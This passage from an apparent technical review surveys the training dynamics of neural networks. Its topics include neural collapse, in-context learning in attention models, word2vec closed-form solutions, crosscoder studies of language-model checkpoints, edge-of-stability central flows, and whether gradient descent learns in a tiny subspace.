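Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, use this argument to study continual learning, in which a network trains on a sequence of tasks and may forget the earlier ones. They train ResNets and vision transformers, sometimes with replay, which mixes stored examples from old tasks into the new training data. They find that collapse appears in each task and derive that the subspace stays the same from then on.

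For classes outside the current training data, they predict that the mean feature lies outside the subspace and is multiplied by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, it halves in about 13,900 steps, or 35 passes through CIFAR-100 at a batch size of 128.

In an experiment on CIFAR-100 without replay, the class means of old tasks lost almost all their component in the new subspace shortly after each task switch. They then looked the same as the means of classes the network had not yet seen. So the subspace is stable only while the task stays the same. A small amount of replay kept old classes linearly separable in the hidden layer, but the output layer needed much more replay to keep classifying them correctly.

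The evidence for a fixed subspace is mostly indirect, since it comes from the alignment of weights and means, not from comparing the subspace at different times. In a deep network, the earlier layers also multiply the push by the matrix in Chizat and Netrapalli's feature-speed formula, which could move the push out of the subspace. Measuring the principal angles between the subspaces at several late checkpoints would show whether this happens.

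### Gradient noise as a rival explanation

Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, explain the final representation by a balance that gradient flow leaves out. Suppose that a layer computes h from its input through a weight matrix, and that g is the direction in which changing h would lower the loss fastest. When training on one example at a time, a step of size η changes h by about ηqg, where q is the mean squared length of the layer's input. The average of hhᵀ stops changing when

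q E[ghᵀ + hgᵀ] − 2λ E[hhᵀ] + ηq² E[ggᵀ] = 0.

The first term represents learning and the second weight decay. The third comes from the finite step size and expands the representation even when the pushes average to zero. It is proportional to η, so it disappears under gradient flow.

Ziyin and colleagues derive what they call the canonical representation hypothesis from this balance and further conditions. It states that the second-moment matrices of a layer's activations and gradients become proportional to each other and to the matching product of the layer's weight matrix and its transpose. They prove that this is equivalent to neural collapse for a classifier that fits its training data almost perfectly and whose output gradients have a covariance proportional to the identity.

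Their experiments support the alignment. In the last layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the alignment score (1 is perfect) passed 0.7 early in training and kept rising. In fully connected networks, more weight decay always improved the alignment.

The alignment doesn't prove that noise caused it, because features and gradients also become proportional in the free-feature model, which has no noise. That model comes to rest at λh = Wᵀr, and Wᵀr is the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Ziyin and colleagues also acknowledge that two of their conditions for full alignment are hard to satisfy at once, because together they imply that the weight updates have no variance.

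Increasing the batch size, which reduces gradient noise, weakened alignment in the early layers of their fully connected networks but strengthened it in later layers, where collapse occurs. This is evidence against a simple version of their theory in which noise drives collapse. It doesn't refute the theory itself, because they also argue that noise can prevent a layer from settling.

A cleaner experiment would train a network several times from the same starting weights, using the full dataset at every step and a smaller step size in each run, while keeping weight decay and total gradient-flow time fixed. If gradient flow is enough to produce collapse, the final features should approach a collapsed limit as the steps shrink, but if the noise balance is essential, the alignment should weaken. The main runs by Zhao and colleagues are not enough to tell which is true, because they all used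 batches of 128 and a fixed number of epochs covers less gradient-flow time at a smaller learning rate.

Measuring the three terms of the balance directly in an ordinary run would take less compute. Zhao and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold twice during training, as the original experiments did. Each cut immediately reduces the noise term tenfold and leaves the other two unchanged. If noise had been balancing much of the weight decay, the features should start to shrink in the directions that noise had maintained, over a gradient-flow time of about 1/λ. If the learning term had been balancing nearly all of the weight decay, the features should hardly change.

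## Transformers: from solvable attention models to language-model checkpoints

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, processes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Its hidden vector for each token also depends on other tokens in the sequence, whereas an image classifier computes an image's features from that image alone. Transformers combine information from different tokens in attention layers. Each token has a query vector and a key vector, and the inner product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much the second contributes to the first. The value weights determine what it contributes. An attention layer usually has several heads, which each perform this computation in parallel.

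Full language models are too complicated for the exact solutions that exist for linear networks. Some researchers therefore solve gradient flow for small models that keep one part of a language model. Others measure features at checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

### Attention heads that learn one direction each

*Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studies in-context learning, in which a network works out a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. Each input sequence contains N pairs (x, y) with y = w·x, followed by a query input x_q whose y the network must predict. Each sequence has its own random w, so memorizing one doesn't help. The inputs x are Gaussian with covariance matrix Λ. The eigenvectors of Λ are the principal components of the inputs, and each eigenvalue λ is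 the variance along one of them.

Ordinary attention passes the query-key products through the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. Linear attention omits this step. With one key vector k and one query vector q per head, the prediction is

ŷ = Σ vᵢ (kᵢ·β)(qᵢ·x_q),

where vᵢ is the head's value weight and β is the average of yx over the examples in the sequence. A feature here is the input direction that a head's key and query select.

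From small starting weights, the heads grow one at a time, and the key and query of each growing head align with a principal component e. Zhang and colleagues therefore set k = q = ve for that head. When the sequence is long, β is close to Λw, so the head outputs λv³(w·e)(x_q·e), and the part of the target along e is (w·e)(x_q·e). Gradient flow then gives

τ dv/dt = λ²v²(1 − λv³).

One factor of λ comes from β and the other from the variance of the query input along e. The head stops growing when v³ = 1/λ.

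A head that starts at a small size v₀ waits for about τ/(λ²v₀). The wait is inversely proportional to the starting size because three small weights are multiplied together, as in the dormant neurons with κ = 3 in Kunin and colleagues' procedure. If the eigenvalues are 4, 2 and 1, and the largest waiting head has the same length at the start of each wait, the minimum waits are in the ratio 1 : 4 : 16. These are minimums because a head of the same length grows more slowly if it is not yet aligned.

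Heads that have not yet learned a component also grow during the earlier plateaus, which shortens the later ones. For example, the third column of the table assumes that three heads start aligned with the three components, all with v₀ = 0.01 and τ = 1. The gaps between drops are then in the ratio 1 : 3 : 12.

| Eigenvalue learned | Minimum wait (relative) | Half-strength time, aligned heads | Loss afterwards, long sequences | Loss afterwards, 31 examples |
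|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.2 | 3 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 25 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 16 | 99 | 0 | 0.78 |

On the plateau after m drops in the loss, the model approximately performs linear regression on the examples using only the first m principal components. In simulations with four components and 31 examples per sequence, the plateau losses matched the formula in all six random starts shown. The theory is incomplete because Zhang and colleagues chose the form k = q = ve partly from simulations and did not prove that training reaches it.

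### The same functions, a different number of steps

Many theoretical studies merge each head's key and query matrices into a single matrix. With enough heads, the merged and separate versions can compute the same functions. But Zhang and colleagues show that the merged version is equivalent to a two-layer linear network whose inputs are products of entries of β and x_q. Like other fully connected linear networks with one output, it learns everything in a single drop in the loss. The time before the drop grows only as the logarithm of one over the initial scale of the weights. The order in which features appear therefore depends on how the architecture multiplies its weights together, even when the data and the functions it can compute are the same.

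Heads in practical transformers have many key-query pairs, and in this model all the pairs in a head share one value weight. Once that weight has grown, the other pairs in the head learn quickly. With eight principal components and four pairs per head, the loss has clear plateaus only before the model learns the first component and after it learns the fourth. Practical transformers might likewise show fewer steps in the loss than the number of directions they learn.

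*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) simplifies the analysis further by starting the query and key matrices as the same small multiple of the identity matrix. In the limit it analyses, the principal directions stay fixed and only their strengths change. This makes the equations much easier to solve, but it has the same limitation as the aligned start in deep linear networks.

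### Plateaus with softmax attention

Zhang and colleagues repeated their simulations with softmax attention. The loss again dropped once in the merged version and several times in the separate version, although their theory doesn't cover this case. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024) analyses gradient flow with softmax for several regression tasks at once. It reduces the motion of the weight matrices to that of their spectra and finds three phases: warm-up, rapid emergence and final convergence.

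The query and key weights may start growing later than the rest of the network. In the model of *Focus and Dilution* (2026), two other weight matrices condense to nearly rank one within a time of order log(1/ε), where ε is the scale of the initial weights. The query and key matrices stay at size ε during this time because their equation has no linear term at the origin. Attention patterns could therefore be among the later features to form, at least when the initial weights are small.

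Sequences of tokens give a more language-like test. A k-gram estimator takes the last k − 1 tokens, finds earlier places in the sequence where the same tokens occurred, and counts what came next. After the sequence A B A C A B A, a 1-gram estimator counts all the tokens and gives A a probability of 4/7. A 2-gram estimator counts only the tokens that followed A and gives B a probability of 2/3. A 3-gram estimator finds one earlier "B A", followed by C, and gives C a probability of 1.

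In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) trained a transformer on sequences from many random languages in which each token depends on the previous three. The test loss plateaued at the losses of the shorter k-gram estimators before it reached that of the 4-gram estimator. They build on earlier experiments by Edelman and others that found the same stages.

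Their explanation is that the gradient is zero at these points, although a network that used more tokens would have a lower loss. Suppose the network predicts exactly the right probabilities given only the last token. It still makes errors, because earlier tokens matter too, but these errors average to zero for each value of the last token. The gradient is therefore zero if every small change to the weights affects the prediction only through the last token and the choice of language.

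For a transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, Varre and colleagues prove that the gradient at constructed k-gram solutions vanishes as the sequence length and the size of the weights both go to infinity. They assume that token embeddings are orthogonal, first-layer attention depends only on position, and the second-layer value matrix is fixed. The theorem uses the loss averaged over all possible sequences. It explains why training would be slow near these solutions, but it doesn't prove that gradient flow visits them in order or determine how long each plateau lasts.

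### Word embeddings from corpus statistics

The attention models above train on artificial data. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) derives a solution that can be compared with training on real text. Word2vec is an older method that learns a vector for each word, called its embedding, from which words occur near each other. Embeddings often support analogies: "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

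Karkada and colleagues replace the word2vec loss with its fourth-order approximation around zero and choose a particular weighting of the word pairs. They also use one embedding matrix W where word2vec normally has two. The loss then becomes, up to constants, ‖WWᵀ − M‖², with

M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / ½(P_ij + P_iP_j).

P_ij is the frequency with which words i and j occur near each other, and P_iP_j is the frequency expected if they were independent. The entry for two words is 1 if they occur together three times as often as expected by chance, and −2 if they never occur together.

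A feature in this model is a principal direction of the embeddings across the vocabulary. Under gradient flow from small random weights, these directions quickly align with the eigenvectors of M and then grow independently. The variance along a direction with eigenvalue λ follows the same S-shaped curve as a mode of a two-layer linear network, reaching half its final value at time of about (1/λ)ln(λ/s₀²), where s₀² is the starting variance. The embeddings therefore gain one direction at a time, starting with the largest eigenvalue, until all their dimensions are used. Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation for random starting weights isn't fully rigorous.

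The test of the theory used 2 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200-dimensional embeddings. Each row of the table gives a score on a standard set of analogies and the rank correlation with human ratings of word similarity on two test sets. The closed-form row comes directly from the eigenvectors of M, with no gradient training.

| Embeddings | Analogies | MEN | WordSim353 |
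|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| simplified model, trained | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| closed form | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| positive log-ratio matrix | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| log-ratio matrix | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

The last two rows come from factoring matrices of log(P_ij/P_iP_j), with negative entries set to zero in the second-to-last row. Word2vec would reproduce a matrix of this kind exactly if its embeddings had enough dimensions, but factoring it predicts the actual embeddings badly. The log-ratio is minus infinity for words that never occur together, so a least-squares fit uses much of its capacity on rare pairs. The closed form and the positive log-ratio matrix have nearly the same similarity scores, so most of the support for the closed form in this table comes from the analogies.

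Word2vec and the simplified model also learn similar features. In both, the top three directions correspond to personal names, government and geography. Directions around the eleventh match closely after some reordering, while those around the hundredth are hard to interpret in either model.

The predicted growth curves also matched those of the trained simplified model, including their scale, even though training used random batches, finite step sizes and large starting weights. Standard word2vec's learning steps are less distinct, and its directions mix slightly over time. When Karkada and colleagues tested the two main approximations separately, the fourth-order loss hardly changed the growth curves. The clean separation came from the weighting of word pairs, which word2vec's recommended settings only approximate.

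The solution also shows that learning more features can make one feature less clear. For example, the difference between the embeddings of "went" and "going" lies mostly along a few of the top directions. As the embeddings gain directions, the part of this difference shared by all such verb pairs first grows relative to the noise, then shrinks relative to it because later directions add mostly noise. Accuracy on analogies can still stay high, because the extra directions also move competing words further away.

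Word2vec ignores word order within a context and gives a word the same embedding in every sentence. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) moves closer to language models by studying next-token prediction with freely trainable features. In this model too, concepts emerge as principal components of the training data's statistics. The closed-form dynamics require the squared loss, whereas language models use cross-entropy. With one reweighting of the squared loss, the model learned all its components at the same time.

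### Following features through pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. To follow features through it, researchers need a way to recognize the same feature at different checkpoints. A crosscoder does this by approximating the hidden vector h_t at each checkpoint t as

h_t ≈ Σ zᵢ dᵢ,t,

where most of the activations zᵢ are zero for any given input. The activation zᵢ is the same at every checkpoint, but the direction dᵢ,t can change. The length of dᵢ,t then measures how strongly checkpoint t represents feature i.

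Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied crosscoders to pretraining snapshots. Most features began to form around the same point in training, and more complex ones appeared later. The later appearance of complex features fits the expectation that models learn strong, simple patterns first. The shared starting point fits less well with each feature having its own waiting time. It looks more like the result of a single event that lets many features start forming, as a growing value weight does in Zhang and colleagues' model, though no one has shown that this is the cause in a language model.

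*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* also traces causal connections between these features and performance on later tasks. This is evidence about what the features do in the model, but it does not test what caused them to form.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares three checkpoints of Pythia-1B, taken after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Features that detect specific tokens give way to features that detect groups, such as nouns formed from verbs, and this shift continues after accuracy levels off. The relative effect of one early feature, which detects the token "-ans" in words such as "vans", falls from 0.53 at the first checkpoint to 0.33 and then 0.15. Replacing the model's activations with the crosscoder's approximation mostly raised the cross-entropy loss by less than 0.2, so the crosscoder captured much of what the model used.

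A feature that fades contradicts the simplest exact solutions, in which directions only gain strength. But gradient flow can make features fade, as in Pesme and Flammarion's diagonal linear network. The crosscoder could also make a gradual change look like a replacement. Because zᵢ is the same at every checkpoint, a detector that slowly broadens from one token to a group has to appear as two features, one that fades and another that grows.

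In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) use sparse autoencoders, a related method that usually learns a dictionary for one set of activations. They compare training checkpoints, layers and model sizes, and find that categories of meaning emerge at distinct points in training and at distinct model sizes. These methods don't always find the same features, so exact emergence times are less reliable. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) cites a paper by Paulo and Belrose whose title gives their main result, "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features".

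### Expansion followed by compression

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many directions the hidden vectors spread across, rather than looking for individual features. They used public checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. The OLMo-2 checkpoints span a run of about 4 trillion tokens. The paper's main measure is an effective rank computed from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are proportional to squared singular values. For singular values of 3 and 1, this effective rank is 1.38, whereas using the singular values without squaring them would give 1.75.

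The loss fell almost steadily, while the effective rank went through three phases. It collapsed at the start of training, while the learning rate was rising and the models produced repetitive text. It then expanded two- to threefold, and later fell again as variance concentrated in the leading directions. Li and colleagues found these phases in both families, and in intermediate layers as well as the last. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model may have gone through further rounds of expansion and compression later in training.

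In the first two phases, effective rank fell and then recovered, as it did in the two-mode linear network with aligned starting weights. But the early collapse in the language models coincided with the rising learning rate, so the resemblance may be accidental.

Neither solvable model reproduces the later compression. The linear network's effective rank doesn't fall again at the end of the example, and each step in Karkada and colleagues' model increases the effective rank until the embeddings reach their capacity. Li and colleagues show that the phases they describe can arise in small models trained with cross-entropy when some tokens are much more common than others and the hidden dimension is much smaller than the vocabulary. Gradient training may therefore still explain the compression, even though the simplest solutions don't.

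Li and colleagues also tested which directions matter for SciQ, a multiple-choice science test. Removing the ten directions with the most variance from the larger OLMo-2 model lowered its accuracy only from 97.0% to 96.6%. Accuracy was 15.5% when they kept only those ten and 30.8% when they kept only the top fifty. The top directions were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for this task. The effective rank gives these directions the most weight, so it could change little when a weak but useful feature forms.

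### Simple statistics first

Distributional simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn simple statistics of their data before complex ones. For text, this usually means learning word frequencies first, then which words follow which, and later patterns that span a longer context. Varre and colleagues cite 2024 work by Nguyen that found such a progression in language models. Earlier evidence comes from *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018), which compared hidden layers using a form of canonical correlation analysis and found that a language model learned parts of speech before topics.

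Li and colleagues compared the output probabilities of Pythia models (1 to 12 billion parameters) with those of a model that finds the longest matching phrase in the training text and counts what followed it. On their test questions, about 89% of the matches were at most five tokens long. The rank correlation between the two sets of probabilities rose during the expansion phase, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA's factual questions improved mostly during the later compression phase. This order agrees with the plateaus that Varre and colleagues found, although the loss fell in visible steps in their work and smoothly in the language models.

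Another, much simpler explanation for this order is that long patterns need more data. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there are 10⁸ possible pairs and 10¹² possible triples. In a text of a billion tokens, each token occurs 100,000 times on average, each pair 10 times and each triple 0.001 times. Real frequencies are very uneven, but even a program that only counted phrases, without gradients, small starting weights or saddle points, would usually learn the short ones first.

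Small models can separate the two explanations. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) analyzes a one-layer transformer that must recall a token from its context when a noise token is also a common answer. All the trained matrices start at zero, and the analysis assumes unlimited data. The feed-forward matrix still learns the noise association first. The value matrix then learns the token identities, while attention remains nearly uniform. Gradient dynamics can therefore favor simple associations even when data is not scarce. Both causes probably contribute in a language model, but the checkpoint studies can't show how much each contributes.

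### Testing a prediction in advance

The checkpoint studies compare weights that training has already produced. Their results can agree with the order that gradient flow predicts, but the counting argument predicts the same order, so this agreement alone is weak evidence about the mechanism. Among the models trained on natural text here, the word2vec-like one comes closest to being predictable in advance, because corpus statistics and training settings determine both its final directions and their growth curves.

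Extending this to a transformer is difficult. Simon and colleagues see complexity as the main obstacle, since the equations are nonlinear and coupled and nobody has a simple description of real data. They point out that measurements are not lacking, because researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient during training. Language models also generally train with adaptive optimizers, which the plain gradient-flow equation omits.

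A small language model could still provide a useful test. Researchers would choose groups of features, estimate their strengths from the corpus, and train the model twice on the same tokens. One run would use the ordinary loss, and the other would use a loss reweighted, as in *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction*, to make those strengths nearly equal. If the strengths determine the order in which features appear through gradient flow, the features should appear at nearly the same time in the second run. If the order depends mainly on how much data each pattern needs, reweighting should change it much less, because both runs contain the same number of examples of each pattern.

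## Realistic step sizes and the claim that training stays in a small subspace

Practical training takes steps of finite size, which matters little where the loss curves gently. Where it curves steeply, gradient descent bounces from side to side, unlike gradient flow, and most of the gradient can then point in directions that contribute almost nothing to learning.

### When gradient descent leaves the flow

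On the loss ½λx², each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. With a step size of η = 0.1 and a curvature of λ = 25, this factor is −1.5, so x goes from 1 to −1.5, 2.25 and −3.38. Gradient flow smoothly shrinks x to 8% of its value over the time of a single step. At this step size, gradient descent diverges when λ is above 2/η = 20, and at exactly 20 it alternates between 1 and −1.

The table gives the factor per step for η = 0.1. The last column uses a well-known correction to gradient flow, which adds the penalty (η/4)‖∇L‖² to the loss.

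| Curvature λ | Gradient descent | Gradient flow | Corrected flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 15 | −0.5 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 20 | −1 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 25 | −1.5 | 0.08 | 0.004 |

At λ = 1 the correction removes almost all of the discretization error. At λ = 25 it increases the error, because it predicts an even faster decay while gradient descent diverges.

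With many weights, the same calculation applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian, as long as the loss is close to quadratic. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, therefore determines whether gradient descent is stable.

### The edge of stability

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen et al., 2021) showed that the sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches 2/η, then hovers there. Theory hasn't yet explained the rise. Because of it, we usually can't explain why training works by saying that the sharpness stays below 2/η.

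*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical run. A vision transformer is trained on part of CIFAR-10 with the squared loss, using all the training data at every step. The step size is 0.01, so the limit on sharpness is 200, and the sharpness reaches it around step 2,900. The weights then swing back and forth along the top Hessian eigenvector, and the swings grow until the loss starts to rise. Before the run diverges, the sharpness drops below 200 and the swings shrink. Similar cycles continue for the rest of training, while the loss falls over the long term.

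The sharpness of a trained network therefore depends partly on the step size. In the 2021 experiments, cutting the step size during training made the sharpness immediately start rising again until it reached the new, higher limit.

The quadratic approximation can't explain the drop in sharpness because it treats the curvature as constant. Suppose the weights alternate between w + xu and w − xu, where u is the top eigenvector, and let S(w) be the sharpness at w. The average of the two gradients is then approximately

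∇L(w) + ½x²∇S(w).

The second term pushes the weights towards lower sharpness and grows with the square of the swing, so a large enough swing removes the steep curvature that caused it. Cohen and colleagues credit this argument to 2023 work by Alex Damian and others.

### A flow for the averaged path

The central flow describes the path that remains after averaging out the swings. With one direction at the limit, it is

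dw/dt = −∇L(w) − ½σ²∇S(w),

where σ² is the mean squared size of the swing. While S is below 2/η, σ² is zero and this is ordinary gradient flow. At the limit, if following the gradient would raise the sharpness further, σ² takes the value that stops it:

σ² = −2 ∇L·∇S / ‖∇S‖².

Substituting this into the equation removes exactly the part of the motion that would increase the sharpness S. The central flow is gradient flow confined to the region where S is at most 2/η. The loss at the averaged weights never rises along this flow, but the measured loss can, because the swings add about σ²/η to it on average. If several directions reach the limit, a covariance matrix replaces σ².

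The two-mode linear network from earlier gives a small test of the central flow. Its modes have σ = 3 and σ = 1 (here σ is a singular value again), and its weights start small, aligned and balanced. A fully learned mode has sharpness 2σ, so the strong mode would reach 6, but with η = 0.4 the limit is 5. On the balanced path, a mode of strength s has sharpness 3s − σ once it is past half strength, so the central flow stops the strong mode at 8/3, or about 2.67. Gradient descent ends up alternating between strengths of 1.60 and 3.90, and averaging its weights gives a strength of 2.63, close to the central flow's value. The weak mode has a sharpness of only 2 when fully learned, so it settles at its target. Both calculations show that this step size prevents the strong mode from settling at its target of 3.

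Cohen and colleagues found that central flows accurately predicted the smoothed loss curves of gradient descent and of RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, on practical networks with several architectures. The flow with the gradient penalty was slightly better than plain gradient flow before the edge of stability but failed at the edge, where most of the discrepancy between gradient descent and gradient flow arises. The derivation of the central flow is informal, so the experiments are the main evidence for it. These experiments use the full dataset at every step, and extending the central flow to small random batches remains an open problem.

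### Deriving and comparing the flows

Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, looks for a limit in which the central flow becomes exact. Berthier writes the loss as g + εh, where g is a steep valley with a level floor and εh adds a slight slope along the floor, and lets ε go to zero. Letting the step size η go to zero doesn't work, because 2/η then becomes too large for the sharpness to reach.

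In the simplest example, x is the position across the valley and y is the position along it. The curvature across the valley equals y, and a slope of ε along the valley pushes y upwards. With step size η = 0.3, the curvature limit 2/η is 6.67, and with ε = 0.01, y rises by about 0.003 per step until it reaches that limit. Swings of size x then push y back down with strength ½x², which balances the upward push of ε when x is about 0.14. As ε shrinks, the swings shrink too, and the path approaches the central flow.

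This limit has three timescales. The swings change sign at every step, their size varies over about 1/√ε steps, and the drift along the valley takes about 1/ε steps. With ε = 0.0001, these timescales are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps.

Berthier's method matches powers of ε without bounding the remaining error, and Berthier presents the results as well-supported conjectures. The method also relies on the assumption that the averaged path stays within the stable region, which can fail in artificial examples. For instance, if the valley is perfectly symmetric and x starts at exactly zero, the swings never begin and y drifts past the limit.

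Other corrected flows keep more detail. In rod flow, consecutive weights w and w′ are the two ends of a rod, and the flow follows the rod's midpoint and length. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derive both flows from a single function of two points,

L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η).

This function's gradient is zero exactly when two steps of gradient descent return to the starting point. For the loss ½λx² and a rod with midpoint m and half-length δ, half of the function is ½λm² + (½λ − 1/η)δ². Rod flow moves downhill in m and uphill in δ, so the rod grows if λ exceeds 2/η and shrinks if λ is below 2/η.

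Regis and Chewi conclude that rod flow averages over only the fastest timescale, so it still shows the oscillations growing and shrinking, while the central flow also averages over the intermediate timescale. They extend both flows to optimizers with momentum, including Adam. In a test with AdamW on a fully connected network, both flows followed the weights more closely than a flow that ignores the oscillations.

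### What changes for claims about features

Gradient flow results are most reliable for early training, before the sharpness reaches its limit. In the vision transformer run, this period lasted about 2,900 steps. The results are also reliable for the two-mode example at a step size of 0.01, because the example needs a sharpness of 6 and the limit is 200.

Results that depend on what gradient flow conserves are less reliable. For a single mode with σ = 1, any pair of strengths with ab = 1 fits the target, where a belongs to the input layer and b to the output layer, and the sharpness is a² + b². If training starts at a = 0.26 and b = 4, gradient flow conserves b² − a² and ends nearby, with a² about 0.06 and a sharpness of about 16. Gradient descent with η = 0.2 can't converge there because its sharpness limit is 10. In eight steps its loss rises from 0.0008 to 16.7 and falls back below 0.01,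 and a² ends at about 1.9. The final function is the same as under gradient flow, but the squared strength of the hidden feature is about thirty times larger.

This run is a deliberately extreme case because it starts far beyond the edge. In practical runs, the sharpness reaches the limit gradually, so the change at each moment should be milder, though it can add up over a long run. Features probably change at the edge, given the earlier finding that the tangent kernel aligns with the targets fastest while the sharpness is falling.

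The central flow has no constants fitted to the run, so it meets part of the standard for an explanation. But computing it requires the top Hessian eigenvectors of the actual network along the whole path. It is a more accurate differential equation than gradient flow, but predicting which features appear still requires solving it.

A practical check is to record the product of sharpness and step size during training. If it stays well below 2, gradient flow is a reasonable model of full-batch gradient descent. Once it hovers around 2, a gradient-flow result about the final features needs separate evidence.

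### Do networks learn in a tiny subspace?

The oscillation also explains a puzzling observation about gradients. For a classifier with k classes, the Hessian typically has about k eigenvalues that are much larger than the rest. The eigenvectors of these large eigenvalues span the dominant subspace, and all directions perpendicular to it make up the bulk.

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, measured the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lies in the dominant subspace. The fraction started small and quickly rose close to one in a fully connected network trained on MNIST, and in a convolutional network and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The fully connected network has about 90,000 weights, and the subspace has ten dimensions.

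The subspace also changed little after about the first hundred steps, although individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated within it. The space spanned by the next ten eigenvectors kept changing. Gur-Ari and colleagues cautiously suggested from these two findings that learning may happen mostly in the dominant subspace. They reasoned that a small step lowers the loss by η times the squared length of the gradient, so the dominant part of the gradient should achieve most of the reduction on its own.

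They noted that this argument assumes the loss is nearly linear over a step. Including curvature, a step along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ and gradient component g changes the loss by

−ηg²(1 − ½ηλ).

The bracket is zero at λ = 2/η. Suppose η = 0.1, and the gradient has a component of 10 along a direction with λ = 20 and a component of 1 along a direction with λ = 0.1. The first direction contains 99% of the squared gradient, but stepping along it doesn't change the loss. The second contains 1%, and stepping along it lowers the loss by about 0.1.

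Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested this suggestion directly in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They trained networks normally for a while, then projected every update onto either the dominant subspace or the bulk subspace. The loss stopped falling when they kept only the dominant part of each update, but training continued much as before when they kept only the bulk part. They concluded that the dominant subspace "is not where the learning happens". This contradicts the inference drawn from the 2018 measurements, though the measurements themselves still hold.

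Later experiments gave similar results. Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, varied when they switched from normal training to dominant or bulk updates on a small subset of MNIST. When they switched to dominant updates at step 30, progress continued until about step 50 and then stopped. For most switch times, bulk updates reached a lower training loss than normal training. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BSFA*, found the same division between dominant and bulk updates in a small transformer that classifies the sentiment of sentences. Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*, also found it when four workers trained separate copies of a network and regularly averaged their weights.

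These replications mostly use small networks and datasets. Zhou and colleagues provide less direct evidence from somewhat larger language models. They estimated the dominant directions from recent updates, then shrank the updates along those directions and enlarged the rest. This roughly halved the training time of two models with 72 and 134 million parameters.

### Why the gradient points the wrong way

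At the edge of stability, the swings across the valley produce large gradients that reverse at every step and nearly cancel. The gradient along the valley, which drives useful progress, is much smaller but keeps its direction. The gradient measured at a single step therefore mostly reflects the swings.

Noise from small batches can produce the same effect below the edge. If the noise in the gradient has variance v, the mean squared gradient along a direction of curvature λ settles at ηλv/(2 − ηλ), and the average loss along that direction then stops falling. With η = 0.1 and v = 1, this is 1 for λ = 10 and 0.005 for λ = 0.1. The squared gradient is about 200 times larger along the sharp direction, although the average loss is no longer falling along either one.

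Larger batches reduce v. This agrees with Belrose and Scherlis's remark in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) that the alignment seems to disappear as the batch size grows. They conclude that the alignment is an artifact of noise, but noise can't be the whole explanation, because Song and colleagues report similar behavior at the edge of stability, where oscillation doesn't need noise. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) takes the noise into account and derives the exact step sizes at which each kind of projected update lowers the expected loss.

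The dominant updates still help keep training stable. When Zakarin and Singh trained with bulk updates alone, the sharpness kept rising, and at larger step sizes the loss often diverged. The central flow suggests this happens because removing the dominant part of each update also removes the swings that push sharpness down. In Zhou and colleagues' transformer, tripling only the bulk updates sped up training, while tripling all the updates made it diverge.

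Belrose and Scherlis use "bulk" for a different subspace than Song does, so their report that training fails when confined to the bulk does not contradict Song's result. Their bulk consists of directions in which a small change to the starting weights remains almost unchanged after training, about 3,000 of the 4,810 dimensions in their small network. Such changes barely affect the outputs on ordinary data, so training restricted to these directions can do little to improve those outputs. Song's bulk, defined by the Hessian, includes nearly every direction in weight space, including ones that do affect the outputs.

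### Weight updates that stay in a fixed subspace

A separate line of work finds that training stays close to a different small subspace. Earlier proofs show that gradient descent updates the weights of deep linear networks within fixed subspaces that depend on the starting weights. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (Xu, Yaras and colleagues, 2026) extends this result in approximate form to some nonlinear networks.

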